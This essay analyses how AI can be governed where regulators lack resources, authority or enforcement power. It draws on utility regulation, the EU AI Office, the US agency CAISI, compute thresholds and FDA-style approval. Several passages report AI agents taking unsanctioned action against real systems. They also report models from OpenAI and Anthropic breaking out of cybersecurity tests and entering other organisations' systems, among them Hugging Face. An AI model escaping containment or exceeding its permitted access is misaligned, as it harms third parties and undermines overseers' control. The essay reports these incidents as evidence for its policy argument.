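# Governing AI where regulators are weak, contested or unable to enforce

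## What a regulator must be able to do, and how it falls short

Most proposals for regulating frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) rely on a regulator, a public agency with legal power over the companies in some field. A medicines agency has such power over drug makers, as does a data protection authority over firms that hold personal records. The proposals mostly assume that the agency will be competent. But many countries have no agency that could regulate AI, and in some rich countries companies or rival authorities dispute the regulator's right to give orders. Electricity regulators in Africa and Latin America and privacy regulators in Europe have had the same problems, and their records give some idea of what goes wrong and where.

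A regulator has to do five things. It makes rules, which usually means turning a statute's general wording into requirements companies can follow. It learns facts by inspecting companies, demanding documents or hearing complaints. It decides whether a company has broken a rule. It imposes a sanction, such as a fine or a ban. Finally, it has to be obeyed, which depends on the company and the courts as much as on the agency. Making rules is the easiest of the five because a parliament can copy another country's statute with little effort, but the country still needs its own inspectors, case law and habit of compliance.

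### The odds of paying a fine

Suppose a company treats a rule purely as a matter of money. Let g be what it gains by breaking the rule, F the penalty, and p the chance that it ends up paying. The rule deters the company when

p × F ≥ g

The chance p is a product of three others, because a penalty reaches the company only at the end of an enforcement chain. Someone has to detect the breach. The regulator then has to take a decision against the company. Then the penalty has to survive any appeal, and the money has to come in. If each probability assumes that the step before it succeeded,

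p = p(detection) × p(decision) × p(collection)

Suppose a developer saves $200 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires. The regulator has a 50 per cent chance of finding out, a 50 per cent chance of then carrying the case through to a decision, and a 40 per cent chance of then enforcing the penalty. The developer therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being penalised (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1), so the penalty has to be at least $2 billion for the expected loss to offset the saving.

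None of those three odds looks disastrous alone, but together they require a fine that few regulators are allowed to impose. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its global turnover under the Online Safety Act, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*. Under a 10 per cent ceiling, only a company with a turnover of $20 billion or more could face the $2 billion penalty, so a smaller developer in the example would profit from breaking the rule.

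Doubling any one of the three probabilities halves the penalty required, but the lowest one limits how much raising the other two can help. Even with perfect detection and decision-making, p in the example rises only to 0.4, and the required fine is still $500 million. If the chance of collection is zero, no fine is large enough.

The condition is a simplification. Companies also lose customers and staff over a scandal, so a smaller fine is enough, while deterring managers who underestimate p takes a larger one. The formula also leaves out legitimacy. Some companies obey because they accept that the regulator has a right to command them.

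### Three deficits

People call agencies "weak" for different reasons. One has too few resources, another has its authority in dispute, and a third can issue orders but can't enforce them. These problems affect different parts of a regulator's work, so the remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A shortage of resources weakens detection first. Wren-Lewis (2010), in *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries*, cites a 2002 survey by the Africa Forum for Utility Regulation in which a third of the agencies had to pay salaries set by the government and two thirds needed government approval for their budgets. An agency on civil service pay struggles to hire engineers and accountants, who are already scarce in poor countries. Sometimes the shortage is deliberate, because a government that dislikes its regulator can withhold funding. The shortage also weakens the decision link, since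 an agency needs lawyers to prepare case files as well as engineers to carry out inspections.

Disputed authority can undermine a regulator's ability to decide a case. In March 2026 the American internet forum 4chan refused to pay a £520,000 fine from Ofcom over missing age checks and other breaches. *US forum 4chan mocks UK watchdog as a giant hamster* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it also questioned whether Ofcom's orders have any force in the United States. 4chan had already gone to a federal court in Washington over an earlier £20,000 fine. According to Hugo's *4chan Challenges Ofcom’s Jurisdiction under the UK’s Online Safety Act*, that suit aims to bar Ofcom from enforcing the Act against the site in America. 4chan disputes Ofcom's right to decide the case at all, whatever the size of the fine. A company that takes this view has no reason to hand over evidence, and a court that shares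 it can void the decision. Ofcom fined 4chan anyway, so in this case the dispute has instead hindered collection of the fine.

A regulator can be unable to enforce its decisions even when nobody seriously questions its authority. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, has imposed just over €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent, according to its table *Fines*, last updated in April 2026. Of the money collected, €17 million came from a single 2022 fine on Meta. Every larger fine is under appeal, including one of €225 million imposed on WhatsApp in August 2021. The Commission cannot collect these fines yet because, under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends it until the court has ruled.

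The companies may yet lose those appeals and pay in full, so the half a per cent collected so far in Ireland should not be treated as the final collection rate. But delay weakens even a fine that is certain to be paid. For a company that earns 10 per cent a year on its capital, a fine payable in five years is equivalent to paying about 62 per cent of its face value today.

European regulators' authority over Clearview AI is disputed, and they have been unable to enforce their fines against it. The American company built a facial recognition service on billions of photographs gathered from the internet without consent. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) puts the European fines at roughly €100 million, none of which had been paid. Clearview denies that European law applies to it, and appears to have no office, assets or legal representative in the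 European Union. When Greece tried to serve its €20 million fine through the consulate in New York, nobody came to pick up the document. No treaty obliges American authorities to collect such a fine. Although one Greek official told Solomon "We don't expect to get the payment," Greece chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight.

Regulators in several countries detected Clearview's violations and ruled against it, but they could not collect the fines, and more staff would not have changed that. The Dutch regulator therefore warned Dutch organizations, which it can reach, that they could face heavy penalties for using the service. It has also looked into whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. The fines were still unpaid in October 2025, when the Austrian campaign group noyb turned to a criminal complaint to test whether prosecutors can get further than regulators have, as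 The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports.

### Four limits of the state around the regulator

A regulator also inherits the weaknesses of the state it belongs to. *Towards a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (Estache and Wren-Lewis, 2009) examines this problem in the regulation of water, power and telephone companies. It builds on the late work of Jean-Jacques Laffont, who had come to think that advisers were exporting a theory of regulation that assumed the institutions of rich countries. The paper identifies four weaknesses, which are limited capacity, limited accountability, limited commitment and limited fiscal efficiency.

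Limited capacity is the shortage of money and skilled staff described above, together with an inexperienced judiciary and poor auditing outside the agency.

When accountability is limited, officials can pursue their own ends. In Laffont's model of collusion, a monopoly knows whether its costs are high or low. The regulator sometimes finds out, and can then report the evidence or hide it, but cannot fake it. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one gains a surplus, R, and will pay the regulator anything up to R for silence. Because bribes are illegal and hard to conceal, each dollar is worth only a fraction, k, to the regulator. The government can therefore keep the regulator honest by paying a reward of k × R for each finding that the firm would rather suppress. If R is $100 million and k is 0.3, the reward is $30 million. That is cheaper than letting the firm keep R, but it is hard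 to imagine under civil service pay scales. The model applies fairly directly to AI, since a developer also knows things about its product that the regulator may not discover.

Limited commitment means nobody can rely on the government to keep its agreements. Between 1985 and 2000, governments and companies in Latin America renegotiated more than 40 per cent of infrastructure concessions outside telecommunications, most at the government's request. A company that expects renegotiation will hold back investment, and one that expects a safety rule to disappear after the next election has little reason to spend money on complying with it.

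Limited fiscal efficiency is the state's inability to raise enough tax to pay for what its policy requires. At prices that covered costs, about 20 per cent of households in Latin America and 70 per cent in Africa or Asia would have had to spend more than 5 per cent of their income on water or electricity. If these households are charged less, someone has to cover the rest of the cost, and the poorest governments can't raise enough tax to do so.

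Mali faced most of these problems at once. In December 2000 it handed its water and power company, Energie du Mali, to a private consortium led by the French firm Saur. The arrangement followed a model that had worked in rich countries, in which prices would cover costs and an independent regulator would keep politicians at a distance. Malians could not afford those prices, and large increases were politically impossible, so the government had to promise subsidies. According to Wren-Lewis, the subsidies and the gaps in the contract kept politicians constantly involved in negotiations, and the regulator gradually lost its independence. The government and the consortium argued over the payments from 2003 and ended the concession in August 2005.

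Hibou and Vallée (2007), in *Energie du Mali, ou les paradoxes d’un « échec retentissant »*, dispute the usual verdict of resounding failure. In their account, the government of President Amadou Toumani Touré wanted affordable prices and cheaper power for industry. These priorities differed from those behind the contract, and the government could find no way to pursue them under terms signed in different political circumstances. Foreign donors had insisted on the concession at a meeting in Paris in April 1998. Malian officials could not agree on what the regulator was for, and the president could not settle the matter. Hibou and Vallée also credit the episode with reviving a public demand for decent service.

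Both accounts are plausible, and they are partly compatible. A regulator whose role its own government has never settled will struggle to decide anything, however good its statute. The utility is back in state hands and still in difficulty. By April 2025 it owed more than $94 million to the body that runs the Manantali dam, according to Africanews' *Mali urged to pay enormous outstanding debt for regional hydroelectric dam* (2025). A debt reported twenty years later is weak evidence of whether the concession could have worked.

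### When a new agency helps

A single case in which everything went wrong can't show which failure caused the damage. In the empirical part of the thesis, Wren-Lewis compared 153 electricity distributors in 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries between 1995 and 2007. Over that period, 66 of them went from having no independent regulator to having one.

The measure of efficiency was the number of employees a firm used for a given quantity of electricity and number of connections. Distributors have to meet demand and have little say over their equipment, so staffing is the main thing managers control. The statistical model compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between firms or countries. Each regulator's governance score came from a survey of more than fifty questions, such as who finances the agency, how its head is chosen, and whether the public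 can read its minutes.

Taken as a group, the new agencies went with no measurable change in efficiency at average levels of corruption. The picture changed once Wren-Lewis separated them by score. In the revised version, Wren-Lewis (2013), in *Do Infrastructure Reforms Reduce the Effect of Corruption?*, the coefficients imply about 10 per cent fewer employees under an agency in the top 70 per cent for governance than under no agency, and about 13 per cent more under an agency in the bottom 30 per cent. The gap between good and bad agencies comes to roughly a fifth of the workforce. (The thesis gives it as about 10 per cent and the revised paper as 25, from nearly identical coefficients.)

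This also depends on how corrupt the country is. At a state-owned firm with no independent regulator, a rise of one standard deviation in national corruption was associated with 19 per cent more employees. Under an independent agency, whether well or badly governed, the association was about two thirds weaker. Badly governed agencies therefore looked worst in the less corrupt countries, where they replaced ministries that had presumably been doing a tolerable job. In the more corrupt countries, a badly governed agency made no clear difference.

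Regulators were not assigned at random, which limits the causal conclusions the data can support. A government that sets up a well-run agency is often reforming other things in the same years, and Wren-Lewis concedes that the data cannot separate the agency's effect from that of the other reforms. Poor performance may also prompt reform, in which case causation could run the other way. The survey measured governance only once, so the analysis has to assume that an agency's governance never changed. Wren-Lewis chose the 30/70 cut-off because it maximizes the difference between good and bad agencies, though the difference remains significant at other cut-offs.

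One check used telecommunications and water regulators as stand-ins for electricity regulators, because a poorly performing electricity firm is unlikely to affect how a country regulates its telephones. In the 2013 paper, the estimated harm from bad agencies then nearly disappears and the benefit from good ones grows. In the thesis, which uses a different set of stand-ins, the harm grows and the benefit is no longer distinguishable from zero. The gap between good and bad agencies is wide in both, so the finding that well-governed agencies are associated with better results than badly governed ones looks fairly solid. The more striking claim, that a bad agency is worse than none, is much less certain. Firms under bad agencies also had about 21 fewer hours of power cuts a year than firms under none, so some of those extra employees may have been doing useful work.

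Electricity distribution in Latin America is very different from AI. Lean staffing is not the same outcome as safety, and a distributor cannot move its wires to another jurisdiction to escape a fine, as an AI company might with its operations. The study still gives a government about to found an AI agency reason to worry about who will appoint the agency's head and who will control its budget, but it is not a basis for forecasting what the agency will achieve.

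## How much capacity AI regulators have in 2026

AI laws are much easier to count than the people who apply them, so most of the evidence on regulators' capacity is indirect. The most detailed evidence dates from August 2026 and comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines "middle powers", which matter as markets or regional rule-makers but host no company building frontier models. They include the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Kenya and Peru. The study excludes the United States and China because frontier developers are based there.

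### Twenty middle powers

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They counted a document only if it defined general-purpose AI (or a branch of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to it. When a completed search turned up nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

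The search found 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions. Of these provisions, 85 (22 per cent) are binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the binding provisions, and about half the jurisdictions have none of their own. Only six of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built a model to test it. (The paper's abstract lists only the EU provision, but its detailed findings include South Korea's.) Ninety of the 136 allow the organization responsible for a system to check it itself.

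The team also listed all 144 public bodies named in these documents. Governments created 31 of them specifically for AI. The other 113 are older institutions, mostly ministries and sectoral regulators, and 29 of those have no formal AI mandate even though their work touches on AI.

Only nine of the 144 bodies are classed as dedicated AI regulators, and five of those, in the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, are institutes that study or test AI and have no enforcement powers. Across all 144 bodies, 48 per cent have some enforcement power, but only four of the 31 created for AI do: the EU's AI Office, two authorities in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill.

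Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI systems. Only the AI Office can act on what it finds, and none of the safety institutes in the study has enforcement powers.

Britain has invested heavily in detecting problems with AI through its AI Security Institute, one of the more capable testers of frontier models. In July 2026 the institute reported nineteen occasions, over ten test runs, on which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But it has no statutory mandate, tests only what companies choose to submit, and cannot order anyone to change a model or make any other binding decision.

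### Weakness or design?

Schwab and colleagues warn against reading all of this as failure. A country without a frontier developer cannot license or tax one, but it can regulate the banks, hospitals and ministries that use frontier models. State testing and rules on how AI is used may therefore reflect a different regulatory design from the EU's. Schwab and colleagues hypothesize that this pattern arises because governments are relying on institutions and relationships they already have, and they leave that explanation for others to test.

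Financial supervision partly supports this reading. Four of the five financial-sector documents in the study contain enforceable provisions, although none is a statute. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued its AI guidance as soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A count of dedicated AI regulators does not include any of this capacity.

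Some small jurisdictions have openly chosen the same route. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein describes the case of the Cayman Islands, which have 89,000 people and a small civil service. A separate AI regulator would make no sense at that scale, so the government is looking to equip its financial regulator and its ombudsman to handle AI. Deasey-Weinstein leads the government's AI work and is defending its approach, but the staffing limits are hard to dispute.

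When an existing regulator takes on AI, its old limits still apply. South Korea's general AI law places binding duties on developers but contains no channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. In many countries, nobody would have a duty to report a model's serious failure if it did not leak personal data, interrupt a service or produce a suspicious payment.

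Other gaps look more like omissions than choices. Of the 127 prohibitions in the study, 56 per cent specify no way to detect a breach. India is the only jurisdiction that treats the lack of a penalty for failing to report an incident as deliberate, reasoning that companies will be more candid without one. Several governments, including Canada's and Singapore's, are first building the capacity to test models and leaving duties on developers for later, which may be sensible if they do eventually impose those duties.

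The design argument is persuasive for AI used by firms that already have a regulator. It is much weaker for dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with making biological weapons, because a bank supervisor in Abu Dhabi cannot deal with them. The study also records the older regulators' legal powers but does not establish whether they have the staff, money or technical skill to use them.

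### What the indices count

Two international indices cover more countries but use cruder measures. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 40 countries on 43 indicators. It assessed the institutions that oversee AI with a single yes-or-no question, whether the government has established or designated an AI governance body, so the size of that body does not affect the score.

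The question also carries little weight. The index averages four "pillars" equally, and the pillar on governance instruments averages seven components, of which the existence of a governance body is one. Its nominal share of the total is therefore

1/4 × 1/7 = 1/28, or about 3.6 per cent

Research publications on AI governance are one of five components in another pillar, so they make up 5 per cent of the overall score. A country can score more for its academics' papers on regulating AI than for having a regulator.

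The other pillar, "governance effectiveness", combines public attitudes to AI, the inclusion of women and other groups, the openness of models and data, and research output. Despite its name, it doesn't measure enforcement. Middle-income countries average 46 and high-income countries 43, partly because people in middle-income countries are more enthusiastic about AI. On legislation, a general AI law in force earns 100 points, even if no one has ever applied it, and a published draft earns 50. The part of the index closest to capacity draws on general ratings of government, such as the World Bank's governance indicators. These cover the wider state, which matters to a regulator's work, but don't measure the capacity of the regulator itself.

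The second Global Index on Responsible AI is a better measure because it separates having a policy from carrying it out. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the center hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025. Where a country had an active framework on a topic such as children's rights or transparency, the experts found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases. The figure was 45 per cent in the Global South, where 78 per cent of the frameworks were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North.

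"Implementation" here covers programmes, standards, budgets and consultations as well as oversight bodies and monitoring. In Africa, the experts found evidence of implementation for 66 per cent of frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability. This is likely because a ministry can run a training course without a regulator, while rules that constrain powerful organizations need someone to enforce them. If so, even the 45 per cent figure overstates how much enforcement there is.

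The rankings also fit poorly with other evidence:

| Country | AGILE Index | Global Index on Responsible AI | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Among the countries whose governance lags behind their AI development | Third in the world | Its privacy regulator has collected 0.5 per cent of the fines it has imposed |
| China | First of 40 | Fifth in Asia | Outside the middle-power study |
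| Chile | Not among the leading group | Fourteenth in the world | One AI bill, not yet passed |
| Nigeria | Not among the leading group | First in Africa | One bill, not yet passed |

Zeng and colleagues do not name Chile or Nigeria among their leaders, but that is weaker evidence than a low rank would be. The contrast with the last column is more informative. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected the country's bill to go no further in its present form. Chile may deserve its place in the Responsible AI index, which covers many human rights topics beyond general-purpose models, but its rank is little evidence of whether anyone in the Chilean government could make an AI company change its behaviour.

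*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) also measures capacity by documents. It treats institutional and regulatory capacity as one of five foundations of AI governance, and its examples are national strategies, data protection laws, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) and regional coordination. A measure based on the enforcement chain would instead count technical staff, cases opened, decisions taken and fines collected.

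### Policies without offices

Indonesia published an AI strategy in 2020 that covers five sectors and runs to 2045. Under the AGILE scoring rules, the country earns full marks for having released a strategy. But *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that the AI ethics council the strategy called for still did not exist in April 2026. Meanwhile, the government introduced facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework, and its National Data Centre suffered a major breach in 2024.

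Bangladesh's national AI policy, released in early 2026, is more ambitious. It proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with court-like powers. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, expect the proposed data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most of them with no background in machine learning. A dozen generalists would struggle to review impact assessments from banks, hospitals and the police at once. Major government databases also cannot exchange data with one another.

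Rwanda approved an AI policy in April 2023 that would cost an estimated $76.5 million over five years. By the end of 2023, the latest year for which figures exist, it had raised $1.2 million, or 1.6 per cent. That was the first year, so the final shortfall may be much smaller, but the Responsible AI Office had not opened three years later.

Most of the examples in Chowdhury and Das's article are strategies and policies, not laws, despite its title. There is not yet an AI statute for a company in Dhaka or Jakarta to break. The problem starts earlier, when a government announces an institution and then doesn't fund or staff it. Chowdhury and Das recommend one well-funded regulator that concentrates on two or three sectors, which seems a better use of a dozen officials than seven new bodies.

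The widest gap between rich and middle-income countries on any of the AGILE Index's four pillars is 24 points, and that pillar measures AI development. The index therefore doesn't support the cited claim that rich countries lead by over 40 points in their ability to put regulation into practice.

### The European Union

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any jurisdiction in the middle-power study. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Office can demand information from developers, evaluate models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25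 computing operations.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with Ofcom's maximum of 10 per cent. A company would need a turnover of at least about $67 billion to face the $2 billion penalty from the earlier example. The power to take a model off the market may therefore deter most developers more than the fine does.

Chowdhury and Das counted around 140 staff across the whole AI Office in April 2026, not all of whom examine models. The Office hires contractors for some of the expertise it lacks. METR, an American organization that evaluates frontier models, has a contract to help the Office assess the risk of losing control of an AI system, one of five kinds of systemic risk for which it has sought outside help. Contracting brings in specialists quickly, but the Office still needs enough expertise of its own to judge their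 advice.

National authorities, which enforce most other parts of the Act, are further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to designate them. Chowdhury and Das report that only eight of the 27 had formally designated enforcement bodies. Deasey-Weinstein reports that eight had named a single point of contact, which is a narrower step, so the eight may not all have had a working authority. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay gives national authorities time to prepare but does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

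The Commission may soon put those powers to their first serious test. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of cybersecurity tests, reached the public internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Those systems included some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). It was still assessing their replies in early December, when Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

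The case shows where European capacity is thin. The Commission knows about these incidents largely because the companies disclosed them, so they are little evidence of whether 140 officials could have detected a breach that a developer wanted to hide. Deciding the case may also be difficult, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this conduct (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*), and some argue that its research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, extra staff would not help. The Commission is in a better position to enforce a penalty than the regulators that fined Clearview AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have European customers to lose.

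### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main body for testing frontier models, has less legal power than the AI Office. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. The department created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming the AI Safety Institute and changing its purpose. It made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing and told it to reach voluntary agreements with developers and to examine models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

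That mandate came from the department, not a statute, and gave CAISI no authority to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Its resources have also been modest. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024. By comparison, Rwanda's AI policy, which covers far more than testing, would cost about $15 million a year.

Voluntary testing can still be useful. A developer may want the government's knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, which it cannot easily get elsewhere, and engineers may speak more freely to a body that cannot punish their employer. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline to take part. Other American authorities have coercive powers. The Commerce Department administers export controls, and California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

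An arrangement that rests on executive decisions is also easy to undo. Zeng and colleagues moved the United States from first place to second in 2025, mainly because of its more lenient approach to AI legislation, such as the repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. A developer deciding how much to invest in cooperating with CAISI has to consider that the next administration may change CAISI's purpose again.

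## What pharmaceutical-style approval needs in order to work

Most of the penalties discussed so far come after a company has broken a rule. Medicines agencies, by contrast, must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that an agency should license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator.

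Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list six conditions that an industry must meet for approval regulation to work. Under approval regulation, a company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may release it. The conditions are an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure risk, testing that the regulator can observe, development that it can observe, and an industry structure that supports the rest. The pharmaceutical industry meets them fairly well. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI did, though they thought that new policies or changes in the industry might alter this.

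### From molecule to market

A drug company first tests a molecule on animals. Before giving it to people, the company needs the FDA's permission, which makes the molecule an "investigational new drug" in law. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in people who have it.

The company and the FDA's staff agree on the end points, the outcomes that will count as success. The outcomes patients care about most, such as survival, can take years to measure, so the agency often accepts a surrogate end point that tends to correlate with them, such as a shrinking tumour.

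The FDA sees the trials and their results at about the same time as the company, though in less detail. The company then submits an enormous dossier with the trial data, manufacturing records and a proposed label. The agency's reviewers do their own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's, and weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

Monitoring continues after approval. The FDA can require further trials, inspect factories, gather doctors' reports of side effects and search electronic health records for signs of harm. It can also change a drug's label or take the drug off the market.

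### Why the tests and the veto need each other

Pharmaceutical-style approval combines testing with control over market entry, but governments often use one without the other. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report test results but did not make release depend on them. An ordinary business licence controls who may enter a market without requiring any experiment.

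The FDA can dictate how companies run drug trials because it can reject a drug whose trials fall short. The trials give the agency the evidence it needs to use that power sensibly.

The veto also makes companies test more than they would choose to. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion from a safe drug and lose $2 billion on a harmful one. If q is the probability that the drug is harmful, the company breaks even when

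(1 − q) × 1 = q × 2

so it would launch whenever q is below one third. A regulator that values a safe drug at $1 billion but puts the damage from a harmful one at $9 billion would approve it only if q were below one tenth. If the evidence so far suggests that q is 0.2, the company would like to start selling and the regulator will refuse. The company has to run more trials, which may show that the drug is safe enough or that nobody should take it.

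Drug companies also have to think about their next application. Because patents expire, the newest drugs earn the most, and even a very profitable company depends on future approvals. Carpenter and Ezell argue that good standing with the agency improves a company's chances of approval and shortens the wait. Frontier developers also rely on a succession of new products, but their models go out of date much faster than drugs do. A delay of a few months would therefore hurt them more and give them more reason to evade the regulator or lobby against it.

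In the earlier example, a developer that skipped safety tests had only a 10 per cent chance of paying a fine. Under approval regulation, that developer has no test results to submit, so the regulator can withhold permission. The regulator still needs an enforcement chain against anyone who sells without approval, but an unapproved product on open sale is easier to notice than a missing test.

Much of this leverage disappears once a drug is on the market. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which draws on a meeting of experts on medicines and AI, finds that the FDA's powers and its record of using them are much weaker after release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of follow-up research that companies promised when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments and submitted another eight for review, leaving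 51 (60 per cent) outstanding.

Some of those studies may have needed more than five years, and the count does not show how much the missing ones mattered. But the FDA is among the best-funded regulators in the world, and these companies wanted its approval for future drugs. A weaker agency should be wary of approving a product in exchange for a promise to test it later.

Who benefits from missing evidence also matters. In drug law, missing evidence keeps the product off the market. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Under a rule like that, missing evidence favours release, so a developer has less reason to look for evidence of harm.

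### Defining the product by computation

A molecule is unusually easy to regulate because it stays the same from the first trial to the last prescription. Researchers can therefore pool data from thousands of patients who took it. Legal categories such as "new molecular entity" determine when a company needs to submit a new application.

AI models are much less stable than drugs. A developer can retrain one on new data, and a customer can connect it to tools that let it do things the original could not. Carpenter and Ezell saw no clear metric for deciding which models were dangerous enough to need approval, or how much a model had to change before it counted as new.

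Legislators have mostly avoided this problem by counting the computing operations used in training. The count is available before anyone has tested the model, and until recently it tracked capability reasonably well. Biden's order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figure. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at 10^25.

In 2024 the AI Now Institute objected that the 10^26-operation threshold was just above the largest model then in use, so it exempted every existing system. Models were expected to grow past it soon, but many didn't need to. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*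 (2026) reports that these included some of the models that advanced the frontier, and quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributing much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. A threshold at that level may therefore cover the largest models but miss those just below it that are still capable of serious harm.

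Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. McCandlish blames reliance on the computation threshold for leaving the incident at Hugging Face unregulated.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. How long would that help? If the computation needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of r each year, then a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take only 10^25 after

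t = ln 10 / ln r years

The usual estimate of r, from data for 2012 to 2023, is about 3, which gives roughly two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes training after the initial stage, and estimates r at 16 to 60. At those rates, the lower threshold would give between seven and ten months. MIRI's range is less settled than the older estimate because it depends on one way of fitting a line through the most efficient models, but even two years is a short time for a legal definition to last.

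A lower threshold also covers more companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put the leading models at around 10^27 operations. Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that this figure is too high for most of Anthropic's models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, although it cannot see their figures.

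A chemist can identify a molecule from a sample, but nobody can reliably work out from a finished model how much computation was used to train it, and developers usually keep the number secret. A regulator that relies on a computation threshold has to trust what the company reports or get access to its records.

Regulators could instead define the product by what it can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that the measure does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale, so that researchers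 can compare models that never took the same test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A legal threshold could work without equal units if the scale reliably placed dangerous models above harmless ones, but nobody has yet shown that a general capability score does this.

A law could also place duties on a company that cover every advanced model it builds. That would avoid most disputes over thresholds for the few well-known developers, but it would not help with a newcomer.

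### Tests that measure risk

Medicines regulators know most of what can go wrong with a drug. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have spent decades learning how to detect liver damage, how often it occurs and how it progresses. Large trials then turn this knowledge into probabilities. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about

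3 / n

A trial of 3,000 patients without a case of liver failure suggests a rate below one in 1,000, provided the patients resemble the people who will take the drug.

AI developers can run far more trials than drug companies can. A million test conversations without a dangerous answer would put the failure rate below three in a million, but a service that handles a billion conversations could still produce 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that real users behave like the testers. That assumption is weaker for AI than for drugs, because someone trying to build a weapon will search for the one phrasing that works.

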